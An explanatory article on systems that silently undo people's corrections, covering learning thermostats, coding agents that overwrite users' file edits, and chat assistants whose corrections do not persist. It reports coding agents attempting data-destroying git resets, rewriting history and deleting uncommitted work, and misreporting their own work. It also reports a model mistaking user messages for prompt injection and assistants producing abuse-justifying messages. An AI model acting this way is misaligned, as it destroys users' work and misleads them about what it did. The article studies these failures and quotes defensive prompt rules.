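Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether the timing of people's corrections helps a robot understand what they want. Timing helped to identify the kinds of movement that prompt corrections and to infer the person's goal from the start of a correction, but it was of little use for working out the exact requirements of the task. The first result is comparable to Kane and Sharma's finding that people override a thermostat sooner when they make a larger change.

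A follow-up, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), separates the timing of a correction from its content, using 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm. One model learned from the period before each intervention, assuming the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse. Another learned from the difference between the corrected movement and the planned one. The first was better at predicting when the next correction would come, and the second was better at inferring where the person wanted the arm to go. Each model performed about as well on new people at the task it was better at.

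The study assumes only that the corrected movement is better than the planned one, which is a weaker assumption than earlier work made. The corrected movement may be just an acceptable recovery. Likewise, a resident who turns a cold room up to 72°F has shown that 72°F seemed better than the previous setting, not that it is ideal. The study did not test whether robots that learn this way need fewer corrections later.

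*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) takes another approach, in which the robot repeats the same movement while a person rearranges the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. If moving a laptop solves the problem, the laptop must have been the reason. In a test where a cup stood next to the laptop, none of the models learned from ordinary corrections that only the laptop mattered, but one learned it from edits to the scene. The researchers generated the examples themselves, so it remains to be seen whether ordinary users would provide such clear ones.

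A household can't easily run this experiment, but everyday variation sometimes provides similar evidence. If the resident chooses 72°F on evenings with a guest and keeps it at 70°F on other evenings, the guest is the likely reason. The thermostat can learn this only if it records who is there and has data from several evenings of each kind.

### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Suppose two homes have identical thermostats and schedules. In one, a guest who likes 72°F is staying for two weeks. In the other, the resident has come to prefer 72°F. Both logs show the same override at 7 p.m. on 14 consecutive evenings. Any rule that uses only the log must treat the two homes alike, so it will either save the guest's temperature as a lasting preference in the first home or make the resident of the second keep repeating the override. Better statistics can reduce the number of homes in which such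 a rule is wrong, but it will still be wrong in one of these two.

The difference would appear on the fifteenth evening, when the guest has gone and the override stops. But by then a thermostat that learns from repetition has already changed its schedule and goes to 72°F by itself in both homes, so neither resident has to touch the dial. If neither changes the setting, the reason may be that 72°F is right, that the resident is out, or that the resident hasn't noticed. Nest's 2014 algorithm treated a lack of changes as a sign of satisfaction. That is a reasonable guess, but it would count all three cases as agreement.

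The log also doesn't record how much a mistake would matter. One resident might not mind an evening that is 2°F too warm, while another might worry about the bill. In the Bayesian calculation, the number of repetitions needed depends on how much a mistake matters and, in a shared home, on whose preferences count.

More sensors could detect a guest, but the resident might still want to keep the new temperature after the guest leaves. Asking the person at the dial whether 72°F is for tonight or every evening could distinguish the two homes on the first day, if that person already knows.

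## Reversions that users cannot see

A thermostat that waits for a second override relies on residents noticing that the first has ended. If they don't notice, they have no reason to turn the dial again, and the log looks the same as if they were content with the schedule.

A silent reversion is unannounced and not easily traced. A reasonable test of "easily" is whether someone who finds the room at the wrong temperature could learn what changed the setting, and when, from the thermostat or app they normally use, without already suspecting the answer. By this test, the same reversion can be silent for one person in a home and not for another.

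### What hides a reversion

Without a notice or a record of the change, a user who sees 68°F on the display can't tell whether the schedule, an away mode or another member of the household set it. When a Californian software designer's Nest got stuck in Away mode, he complained to Yang and Newman that it "doesn't tell you what it is doing".

When a thermostat reverts a setting without a notice or a record, people have to rely on how the room feels, and rooms change temperature slowly. Oklahoma State University warns students in its residence halls that a room may take up to an hour to reach the temperature they select. A room also takes time to drift away from that temperature, so if a setting reverts at 2 p.m., the student may not feel warm until nearly 3 p.m., and may then blame the weather.

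Small changes are even harder to feel. Seasonal Savings, an optional feature of Nest thermostats, saves energy by shifting scheduled temperatures a fraction of a degree a day, typically by about 2°F in total. The biggest adjustments usually come while people are asleep or out, and Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* tells users that they "may never even notice" the changes. SoCalGas, a Californian gas utility, cites Nest's results from Massachusetts in the winter of 2015, when participants' setpoints fell by an average of 1.3°F over three weeks, or about 0.06°F a day, which is too little to feel from one evening to the next.

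Delay and small size affect how long a silent reversion goes undetected. They don't make a reversion silent by themselves, because a clear notice would alert the user even to a late, small change.

### Four hard cases

If a thermostat ends an override after two hours and its screen shows only the new setpoint, the reversion is silent for a resident who has never read the manual. The manual explains the two-hour limit but doesn't record when an override expires, so the resident would have to suspect an expiry before looking it up. Oklahoma State publishes a similar rule, under which the thermostat moves to 78°F when the last person leaves a room and to 80°F after 16 hours. A student who hasn't read the rule may think a roommate changed the 70°F setting.

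A notice can also reach the wrong person or arrive too late. In June 2021, during a hot spell in Texas, a woman turned the temperature down before taking a nap with her infant daughter. Her husband, Brandon English, came home to find the house at almost 80°F. According to Government Technology, soon after she woke up she received an alert on her phone that someone had adjusted the thermostat remotely for a three-hour "energy saving event". The alert let her trace the change, but it didn't help while she was asleep. A babysitter who had turned the temperature down would have received no alert, so the reversion would have been silent. PolitiFact describes what appears to be the same family and adds that the thermostat came with a new home security package, so the family may not have thought of the electricity company.

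In Galveston, Karen Rogers's daughter noticed that the thermostat was going up without her consent. Rogers found the change recorded in an activity log as an energy-saving event started by the utility. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) includes a reply from EnergyHub, the company that ran the program, saying that all participants had actively agreed to the terms and could opt out of an event at any time. But people can't opt out of an event they don't know about, and agreeing to a program months earlier doesn't tell them when an event is happening.

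Whether the Galveston change was silent depends on whether people normally check the log. The log named the utility, so it passes the test for anyone who would normally look there. If it is in a menu that nobody in the household opens, the change is silent for them, and the log only helps explain the problem after they notice it and investigate, as Rogers did.

Seasonal Savings is the reverse case, because its changes are hard to feel but easy to trace. The thermostat asks permission first, shows an icon while the feature is active and sends a notice at the end. The app's energy history puts a gold ring around each temperature the feature has changed. Even if the feature slowly undoes a correction from 68°F to 70°F, the reversion isn't silent for the person who enabled it, though it could be for a partner who doesn't use the app and never noticed the icon.

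On older thermostats, Google says, turning the heat back up makes the changes from Seasonal Savings subtler the following week but doesn't stop them. On the fourth-generation model, editing a preset by hand stops Seasonal Savings from changing that preset.

### Automation surprises

Aviation researchers studied the general form of this problem in airliner cockpits. *Mode confusion* occurs when an automated system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes, as when a resident thinks the thermostat is following its schedule but it is in away mode. It can lead to an *automation surprise*, where the system does something the operator didn't expect or fails to do something they did. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that such surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the system acts without an immediately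 preceding instruction, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They paraphrase one complaint as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." Pilots generally discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behaviour, such as flying through its target altitude without levelling off, rather than from their displays.

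A thermostat meets all three conditions, and its mistakes are usually much less obvious than a missed altitude. This makes them less dangerous, but it also lets a wrong setting last for weeks without surprising anyone.

### What a system learns when nobody objects

Nest's 2014 algorithm counted a lack of changes as satisfaction, and Nest Labs evaluated the redesign the same way. It took the smaller number of adjustments and schedule edits in its trial as evidence that the new algorithm adapted better to people's preferences. The placebo group makes that conclusion more credible, because both groups presumably included people who gave up on correcting the thermostat. But the count alone doesn't show whether people liked the schedule or had stopped trying to fix it.

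An earlier system deliberately tested whether people would object. Mozer's *The Neural Network House* describes a converted schoolhouse near Boulder, Colorado, where software controlled the heating, lighting, ventilation and hot water. The software tried to minimise the combined dollar cost of energy and discomfort, and it inferred discomfort from the occupants' overrides. Occasionally it set the lights dimmer than its estimated optimum. If nobody complained, it lowered the estimated cost of the dimmer setting, and eventually it treated that setting as optimal.

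This method counts discomfort only when someone acts on it. That may be acceptable for lighting, because people notice a dim lamp immediately and can easily reach the switch. It is riskier for heating, where a slow enough change could be counted as acceptable only because nobody felt it.

People also leave settings alone when they feel uncomfortable. For *Catch My Drift* (2014), Clear, Friday and colleagues replaced the heating controls of eight students at a British university for about 50 days in winter. A "Make it warmer" button raised the target temperature by 3°C for 90 minutes, after which the system returned to its own target. One student, called Kate in the study, said her room got a bit cold at night, but she couldn't be bothered to turn on her laptop to change it. Another, Chloe, pressed the button 29 times in 46 days and often felt it wasn't worth the effort.

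A learning system would have counted those cold evenings as satisfaction, and it would have been partly right. Kate felt more comfortable overall by the end of the study, and Chloe found an unheated room less unpleasant than she had expected. Two other students, James and Luke, wanted the heating on as much as possible and listened for the radiator valve. It happened to make a noise when it closed, so they could tell that the override had ended and press the button again.

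The system's own target also fell by 0.2°C a day, which could have shown whether people notice slow changes. But insulation and heat from neighbouring rooms kept the temperature up, so this target soon had no effect on the heating.

*Nudgeable, to a degree* (2025) describes a larger experiment in 566 residence hall rooms at the University of Delaware. Researchers varied the default temperature and how often the thermostats discarded residents' settings and returned to it. The defaults influenced residents' settings in every version of the experiment. The main reasons appeared to be the effort of repeatedly changing the temperature, concern for other people's comfort, and not knowing how the thermostats worked. Some residents kept the default because they did not believe they could change it, so their inaction did not show whether they were comfortable.

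The temperature people choose on a thermostat depends partly on the default they start from. Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, randomly varied the default settings in an office building for six weeks in winter. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered employees' chosen setting by 0.38°C on average. A thermostat that lowers the temperature and then learns from what people do next is therefore learning partly from the effect of its own change.

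### How far one quiet day can mislead

The earlier Bayesian example shows how large the error can be. It assumed that 90% of people with a lasting preference, and 10% of everyone else, would repeat the override the next day. A single day without a repeat therefore lowered the probability of a lasting preference from 0.20 to 0.03.

But suppose that only 40% of people with a lasting preference repeat the override, because the others haven't noticed the reversion or don't think another attempt is worthwhile. The chance of a quiet day from someone with a lasting preference is then 0.6, not 0.1, and the correct estimate is

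(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.84 ≈ 0.14

A quiet day still makes a lasting preference less likely, but the thermostat's estimate is about five times too low. The error grows with each further quiet day, and how fast it grows depends on why people are quiet:

| Quiet days in a row | Thermostat's estimate | Correct if 40% repeat on any given day | Correct if 60% have given up for good |
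|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

In the middle column of correct figures, the resident has a new chance each day to notice and respond. In the last column, 60% of people with a lasting preference never touch the dial again, while the other 40% repeat the override every day. After one quiet day, a resident with a lasting preference must be among the 60% who gave up, so further silence is not evidence against a lasting preference. The probability of a lasting preference even rises slightly as the silence continues, because some people without one would have turned the dial by then for other reasons.

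People who notice only every other reversion have the same problem as people who are home only every other evening. Each quiet day cancels an override, so the thermostat's estimate never rises above 0.20. With the 40% figure, the correct estimate is already 0.40 after one quiet day and one repeated override.

The 40% is an illustration. The real figure can't be calculated from a thermostat's log alone, because the log records only the overrides that people made. The figure probably also varies with the size of the change. A resident who asked for 78°F and got 68°F is much more likely to notice than one who asked for 70°F.

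### The case for quiet automation

Few people want messages about their heating. Yang and Newman found that Nest owners were rarely interested in how the system worked unless something went wrong. Yang and Newman also expected that people might one day live with dozens or even hundreds of such services. The ENERGY STAR example schedule changes the temperature four times a day, so a notice for every change would mean 28 a week from one thermostat. Many people would stop reading the notices, including the few that mattered. Woods and Sarter list a similar objection from pilots, "Stop interrupting me while I am busy," alongside the complaint about changes creeping in.

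Notices could also reduce energy savings by prompting people to reverse changes they would not otherwise have minded. In a supplementary winter experiment, *Nudgeable, to a degree* found that returning thermostats to an efficient default every week saved roughly 9% on top of the savings from the lower setpoints. Residents' views of the main experiment were neutral to slightly positive on average. A message at every reset might have led more of them to turn the heat back up.

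This argument is good where people don't mind the lower temperature, but weaker where they dislike it and think they can't change it. For that reason, *Nudgeable, to a degree* leaves open whether residents were better or worse off. Silent changes may also save less energy than they seem to. Rogers told KPRC 2 that her family might have used more electricity trying to make the house comfortable again.

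The system could avoid constant messages by giving notice only when it replaces a setting that a person has chosen. An ordinary night-time change would then need no message. Even in Kane and Sharma's single-occupant homes, where people made an average of 0.9 manual changes a day, the system would send less than one notice a day on average if each override produced at most one. Many would produce none, because people often replace their own settings before the system does.

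In practice, the rule requires the system to recognise the override, and EcoFactor's formula would miss one that happened to match a planned change. The system also has to compare each new setting with the person's last choice, not the previous day's setting. If a thermostat moves 0.1°F a day and sends a notice only for daily changes of at least 1°F, it can undo a 2°F correction in 20 days without notifying the person. If it compared each setting with the person's last choice instead, it would send a notice on the tenth day.

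Notices would also help the system learn. If people know the thermostat has replaced their setting and can easily restore it, leaving the new one alone is better evidence of what they want. In the example, if a notice raised the share of people who repeat a lasting preference from 40% to 90%, the thermostat's estimate of 0.03 after a quiet day would be correct. A manufacturer could measure the effect by sending notices to a random half of homes and comparing how often people in each half restore their settings.

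## Coding agents that revert their users' edits

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. The user can correct the same files by hand, but the agent sometimes removes the correction in its next change without telling the user. The agent may never have read the user's edit, or it may have read it and removed it anyway. The file looks the same in both cases, but the two failures need different remedies.

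### Writing from an old copy

When an agent reads a file, the text is copied into its context, the material the model works from at each step. That copy doesn't update when the file changes. Suppose a user asks an agent to turn off caching in a five-line settings file, and the agent reads the file at 10:00. At 10:01, the user raises the timeout from 30 to 60 seconds and saves the file. At 10:02, the agent writes the whole file back from its copy, which turns off caching but also resets the timeout to 30 seconds.

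| Line | Agent reads (10:00) | User saves (10:01) | Agent writes (10:02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `timeout = 30` | `timeout = 60` | `timeout = 30` |
| 2 | `retries = 3` | `retries = 3` | `retries = 3` |
| 3 | `log = "info"` | `log = "info"` | `log = "info"` |
| 4 | `cache = true` | `cache = true` | `cache = false` |
| 5 | `port = 8080` | `port = 8080` | `port = 8080` |

The agent turned off caching as requested, but it also reset the timeout to 30. It never read the user's value of 60, so it was not rejecting the user's choice.

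Database engineers call this a *lost update*. For example, two shop assistants look up the stock of a product and both see 10. One sells three and saves 7, then the other sells two and saves 8. The database now shows 8 when only five are left, because the second save overwrote the first.

A lost update in code can be very hard to trace. Programmers often review an agent's work by comparing the files with the last *commit*, a snapshot saved in the version control system Git. In the example, the user had not committed the new timeout, so the last commit also has 30. The comparison shows only the change to the caching line, and an agent that reports changing only that line appears to be right. If the user had committed the 60 first, the comparison would have shown it going back to 30. Committing an edit straight away is therefore an easy way to make a later reversion visible.

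Databases can prevent lost updates by locking a record while someone is working on it. This is awkward with an agent because the user might have to wait a long time. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical turn in Anthropic's Claude Code, from the user's message to the agent's reply, took about 20 seconds, but one in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. A lock that ended with the turn also wouldn't protect the edits many users make between turns, when the old copy is still in the agent's context.

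A version check is more practical. Before each write, the software compares the file with the version the agent last read. If they differ, it refuses the write and the agent has to read the file again.

Smaller writes also help, because if the agent replaces only line 4, the user's change to line 1 survives. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a tool for such partial edits, `apply_patch`, which OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* strongly recommends to developers who build their own agents. But partial edits can't prevent every conflict. If the user changes the timeout from seconds to milliseconds in one file while the agent writes code in another that still assumes seconds, both edits survive and the program is wrong. Partial edits and version checks also don't protect text that the user has typed but not saved, because it isn't in the file on disk.

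### Removing an edit the agent has read

A version check doesn't help when the agent has read the latest version and decides to change it. In the example, the agent might see that a test expects a timeout of 30, assume the 60 is a mistake and change it back.

An agent can also remove a user's edit while cleaning up. The command `git reset --hard` returns every file that Git tracks to its state at the last commit, and `git checkout --` can do the same for particular files. An agent whose attempt has failed might use either command to start again, discarding the user's uncommitted edits along with its own.

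OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, a safety report published with the model in November 2025, says that Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they came across edits a user had made during a run. The statement gives no rate and doesn't explain why the models did this. They might have mistaken the edits for their own errors, or recognised them as the user's and judged them wrong.

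OpenAI responded by changing how it trained the agent. During reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives rewards for good behaviour, a second model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent received a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also built a new test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports the same finding and training for the next model, and its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports them again for a later one.

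This reward depends on what happens to the edit, not on why. It could therefore discourage an agent both from removing edits on purpose and from accidentally overwriting them with an old copy of the file, provided that some of the simulated edits arrived after the agent read the file and before it wrote to it. But as OpenAI describes it, the reward doesn't depend on whether the edit was any good, so an agent could earn it by keeping a harmful edit.

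### The written instruction

OpenAI also gives the agent written rules. The recommended prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, which began as the default prompt for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, contains the line "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make unless explicitly requested". More specific rules follow:

- If someone has changed a file that the agent recently worked on, the agent should read the changes carefully and work with them.
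- If the changes are in unrelated files, it should ignore them.
- If unexpected changes appear while it is working, it should stop immediately and ask the user how to proceed.
- It should never use `git reset --hard` or `git checkout --` unless the user has requested or approved it.

According to the prompt, the user made these changes. This is a sensible default but not always true, since an automatic formatter or a second agent may have changed the file. Treating all such changes as the user's is still safer, because undoing an unwanted formatting change is usually easier than redoing an hour of uncommitted work.

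When an unexpected change appears in an unrelated file, one rule in the prompt requires the agent to continue and another requires it to stop. The prompt also discourages the agent from ending its turn with questions unless it is "truly blocked". An agent that stopped for every saved file would be tiresome to work with, but if it rarely stopped, it would have to guess what the user wanted. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added prompting to the Codex command-line program so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

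A written rule also can't protect an edit that the agent has no record of. In the five-line example, an agent with no sign that the file had changed could follow every rule and still restore the old timeout. The rule needs to be paired with a version check, or at least with rereading files before writing to them.

### What session logs can measure

These reports don't show how often agents revert edits in ordinary work. The largest public source of evidence is SWE-chat, a growing collection of sessions from developers who installed a tool that records their conversations with agents and links them to commits. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories.

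Users and agents often both contribute code. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the SWE-chat data and found changes by the user in 59.0% of sessions. In the September data, people wrote all of the committed code in 25.0% of sessions and shared the writing with the agent in 33.9%. These shares add up to almost 59.0%, so that figure probably includes sessions in which the agent only answered questions or ran commands. It is not the share of users who edited a file while the agent was working on it.

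Baumann and colleagues also measured how much of the agents' code people kept. For each commit, they started from the previous commit, replayed the agent's edits, and labelled every line the agent had added. They then checked which of those lines were in the new commit. About 59.4% of the lines survived. Users deleted 29.8% and the agents overwrote 8.1%, which leaves less than 3% that users rewrote. These figures exclude sessions in which people wrote all the code and sessions whose changes the researchers couldn't match clearly to commits.

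Survival was 44.3% in the first data release, in April 2026. Agents may have improved, but the mix of sessions also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8%.

The survival rate measures how often people discard an agent's code. In a silent reversion, the agent discards the user's code, and this method can miss that completely. In the five-line example, the timeout is 30 in the previous commit, in what the agent writes, and in what the user unknowingly commits. The method compares only those three versions, so it can't detect that the user had changed the timeout to 60. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions can be wrong when a person and an agent change the same file at once.

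They also found that users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts in Claude Code sessions. Pushback, which a language model identified, included corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. Most of it may have been unrelated to lost edits. In one session with a very low success rating, for example, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. This was not a reversion, because the agent had never applied the corrections.

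### Counting complaints

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents. Of these, 5,785 came from an earlier version of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not independent. The other 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories.

A language model read each session and extracted episodes in which the developer had corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of them for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

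In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent violated an explicit constraint, and in 22.58% it misreported its own work. An episode could fall into both categories. The cause closest to a reversion was "context loss", at 4.30%, in which the agent lost track of something from earlier in the conversation. For example, it might return to a previous interface design or delete something the developer had asked it to keep. But context loss also includes forgotten instructions that never involved an edit. The cause labels are also uncertain, since the language model's labels matched the experts' only 72% of the time.

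A more serious limitation for this question is that Tang and colleagues counted only problems that a developer raised in the conversation. They deliberately left out cases in which someone silently rejected the agent's output or edited the code directly. The episode in the example wouldn't count if the user typed 60 again without comment or never noticed that the old timeout was back. The 4.30% is a share of complaints and can't be converted into a rate of reverted edits.

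The study shows that users can't rely on agents to catch their own mistakes. Among the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without being asked in only 2.99%, while 91.49% needed a developer to object. Damage that was hard to reverse was very rare, with 11 cases in all, but in one example an agent rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

Measuring how often coding agents revert users' edits would require a record of the file at every save, including who saved it. Researchers could then count the lines that a user wrote and an agent later removed, and check whether the agent had read those lines first and mentioned removing them. This would distinguish lost updates from deliberate removals, which is often impossible with conversation logs alone.

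### When the user's edit is wrong

Tan and colleagues studied the opposite risk, that an agent keeps an edit it should have questioned. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, each with tests that show whether a repair works. Their method had four steps:

1. Three models attempted each task, and the researchers used the code that these models had edited or read to identify the parts that mattered.
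2. A separate agent wrote a small edit to that code, averaging seven lines, that looked like a confident developer's honest mistake.
3. The researchers checked that the edit did not fix the bug and that adding it to a known correct repair made the tests fail. For 42 of the 192 edits they used, the known repair no longer fitted the changed code, so they could not test the combination.
4. When the agent under test reached the relevant code, the software inserted the edit and sent a message from a simulated user who believed it was right. This could happen up to three times. By the third message, the user was insisting that the agent stop reverting or rewriting the edit.

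Eight tasks had no suitable edit, so the agents received only the messages.

Across nine models, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The losses ranged from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the share of failed runs in which the agent had changed or removed the user's edit, counting only tasks the model had solved when working alone.

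| Model | Solved alone | Solved with the wrong edits | Failures where the agent changed or removed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 52.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 18.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 49.1% |

The two MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GLM 5.1 or better when working alone, but their performance dropped much more when the user interfered. Models that challenged the edits more often tended to have smaller drops. However, there were only nine models, and the pattern could also arise because stronger models are better at both spotting a bad edit and repairing the bug.

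Interruption alone doesn't explain the losses. Across the same seven models, the average score changed by only 0.1 points when the researchers inserted small helpful edits, but fell by 7.2 points when they inserted wrong edits. In two tests on longer tasks, wrong edits lowered the average by 4.9 and 3.4 points, but each test used only 25 tasks.

### How agents failed with the wrong edits

Tan and colleagues used a language model to judge all 526 failed runs on tasks that the models had previously solved. In 63.3% of these failures, the user's mistaken code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent had replaced the edit with something that was also wrong, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the problem.

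One task involved a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. When a program renamed a type of record, Django saved the new name to the wrong database. The simulated user added a check that stopped the renaming early for any database other than the default one. MiniMax M2.7 corrected the line that saved the name but left the user's check in place, so for the other databases, the renaming still stopped before it reached that line.

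Claude Opus 4.8 failed differently on another Django task. It mistook the user's messages for a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It ignored the messages and wrote a correct repair, but it never removed the code the user had added, so the final file contained the repair followed by three copies of the user's edit. The test setup may have partly caused this failure, because a real user's message would normally be easier to distinguish from command output.

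### Why keeping every edit is not the answer

An agent that never reverted a user's edit would have to keep the early check in the renaming task, leaving the bug that the same user had asked it to fix. The user's request and edit conflict, so preserving the edit doesn't settle what the user wants.

As OpenAI describes it, its training rewarded agents as if the user's edit were always worth keeping. SWE-Touch scores agents as if the edit were never worth keeping, because Tan and colleagues chose only edits that were wrong. In ordinary work, people make both kinds of edit. The person who raised the timeout to 60 seconds may know that the server is slow in the mornings, which no file in the project mentions, while the person who added the early check has overlooked something that a failing test would reveal. An agent trained only on edits worth keeping could learn to defer too much, and one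 trained only on wrong edits could learn to overrule people who are right.

SWE-Touch also can't distinguish poor judgement from obedience. Its simulated user told agents to keep the edit, so some runs that ended with the mistake in place may have failed because the agent obeyed. An agent that kept the edit and clearly explained why the bug remained would still fail the tests. But obedience can't explain every failure. In a smaller comparison of four models, the researchers inserted the edits without any message, and the share of tasks solved still fell by 1.0 to 9.5 points. Those agents hadn't been told to keep the edits, so they either didn't notice the change or didn't work out its consequences.

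GPT 5.5 lost the least in the main test, but often by doing what OpenAI's prompt forbids. In a sample of ten runs, it acted against the user's final edit in nine. Scoring well on this test can therefore conflict with respecting users' edits. The result doesn't show that GPT 5.5 ignores the Codex rules, because Tan and colleagues ran every model in the same general-purpose agent software, not in Codex.

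An agent can avoid some of this conflict by gathering evidence before it changes the user's edit. In the renaming task, it could run the tests on a separate copy of the project, with and without the user's check, and report that the bug persists only when the check is there. It would leave the user's file unchanged until the user had seen the result. This doesn't settle who should decide if the user still insists, but the user would at least know about the disagreement.

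Agents currently seldom ask users for clarification. In the SWE-chat data, Claude Code stopped to ask in only about 3% of turns. Asking interrupts the user, however, and if the user's change and the agent's work are compatible, as with the timeout and the caching, the agent can keep both. It needs to ask only when the edit prevents it from doing what the user requested.

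## Chat assistants whose corrections do not carry over

Suppose someone who has moved tells a chat assistant, "Do not use my old address." The assistant agrees and puts the new address on the letter it is drafting, but a month later it drafts another letter with the old one. Unlike a coding agent, which can reread a file to find a user's edit it missed, a chat assistant often has no file to check, so the correction lasts only as long as the software keeps sending it to the model.

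### Four places for one correction

A language model keeps nothing between replies. As Natangelo explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), the software has to send the conversation again every time the user writes. What companies call memory is mostly text that the software stores elsewhere and puts back into the prompt. That leaves four places where the correction about the address could be:

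- **The current conversation.** The model receives the user's exact words with every new message. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, the oldest text drops out, however important it is.
- **A compressed summary.** Software that shortens a long conversation might keep "the user has moved" and lose the instruction, or keep the old address and lose both.
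- **Saved notes.** The assistant may write a note for later conversations. "User prefers the Oak Road address" is weaker than what the user said, and an older note may still give Elm Street as the user's home.
- **The trained weights.** These are the numbers that determine how the model responds, and users can't change them by talking to it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use conversations from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. But one address among millions of conversations is unlikely to become a dependable rule for one person.

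Even within the current conversation, a vague correction may not work. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) planted a wrong number in arithmetic problems and then corrected Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Telling the model that something above was wrong produced the right answer 42% of the time after one turn that reused the wrong number, but only 4% of the time after eight such turns. Naming the mistaken part worked 79% of the time after one turn and 50% after eight. Each percentage comes from only 24 runs, but specific corrections worked better at every conversation length Kwon tried.

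### Corrected today, wrong again next week

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested whether a correction carries over to a new session. In December 2025, they sent six AI systems 1,600 requests each for messages justifying digital abuse, mostly of a current or former partner. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of them but complied with 142 and 54. When the researchers replied in the same conversation that the message was harmful, the systems acknowledged the harm and accepted the criticism every time. The researchers then sent the same requests in fresh sessions:

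| System | Complied at first | Complied again the same day | Complied again a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 142 | 137 (96.5%) | 140 (98.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 52 (96.3%) | 54 (100%) |

These relapses should be expected, as Lyu and colleagues themselves point out. The new sessions contained nothing from the earlier conversations, and companies don't retrain a model because one user has objected, so the model received the same request as before with no sign that anyone had criticised its answer. The few refusals are probably due to the randomness in how models generate text. The result shows what users encounter if they assume that a correction has changed the system, but it doesn't show that the systems were insincere when they accepted the criticism or that they forgot it during the week.

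The unwanted messages returned by themselves because they came from the model's trained behaviour. An old address can't return that way, because a model doesn't learn where an ordinary user lives during training. In a session without memory, it would have neither the old address nor the new one. If the old one reappears, the software must have supplied it, for example from a saved note, a past conversation or a file.

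The researchers also put a warning that cited a European directive on violence against women before the request. All six systems then refused almost every time, including four that had refused fewer than 1% of the original requests. The systems could follow the rule when it was in the prompt, so assistants need a way to add corrections to later prompts.

### Summaries that keep the wrong conclusion

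A summary can carry a correction into a new session, but it can also make later corrections impossible. In one of Kwon's problems, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. A planted error puts the pens subtotal at $27, so the model arrives at $55. A new session then begins with only a short note about the first, and the user says the pens subtotal is wrong.

If the note contains only the $55 total, the model has nothing to recalculate from. Neither Llama 3.1 8B nor the much stronger Grok 4.3 recovered any correct totals from such notes. When the notes instead contained the quantities and prices, the models recovered 99% to 100% of the correct totals. Adding filler to the total-only notes didn't help, so the difference wasn't due to length.

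Kwon calls the note with only the conclusion a *lossy memory* and found that it could be worse than no memory. Llama and Grok declined to answer every time when the note was blank, but when it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined with either note. But when Kwon required them to fill in a number, as software often does when a model uses a tool, they entered the old wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases if it was in the note, and never if the note was blank.

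The user can get around the problem by supplying the right answer. Llama and Claude Sonnet then always used it, but Claude Opus used it in only 22% of cases and otherwise declined to answer. Supplying a new address is easy because the user knows it, but the conclusions the assistant drew from the old one are harder to correct. For example, a summary might contain the facts that parcels arrive in two days and that the nearest pharmacy closes at six. If it doesn't link both facts to Elm Street, they will remain after the address is corrected.

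*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested what happens when a fact is corrected but a conclusion drawn from the old version stays in memory. Models answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly with the outdated conclusion in memory and 99.6% with it removed. Accuracy was 99.1% when an unrelated statement of the same length replaced the conclusion, so the outdated content caused the drop.

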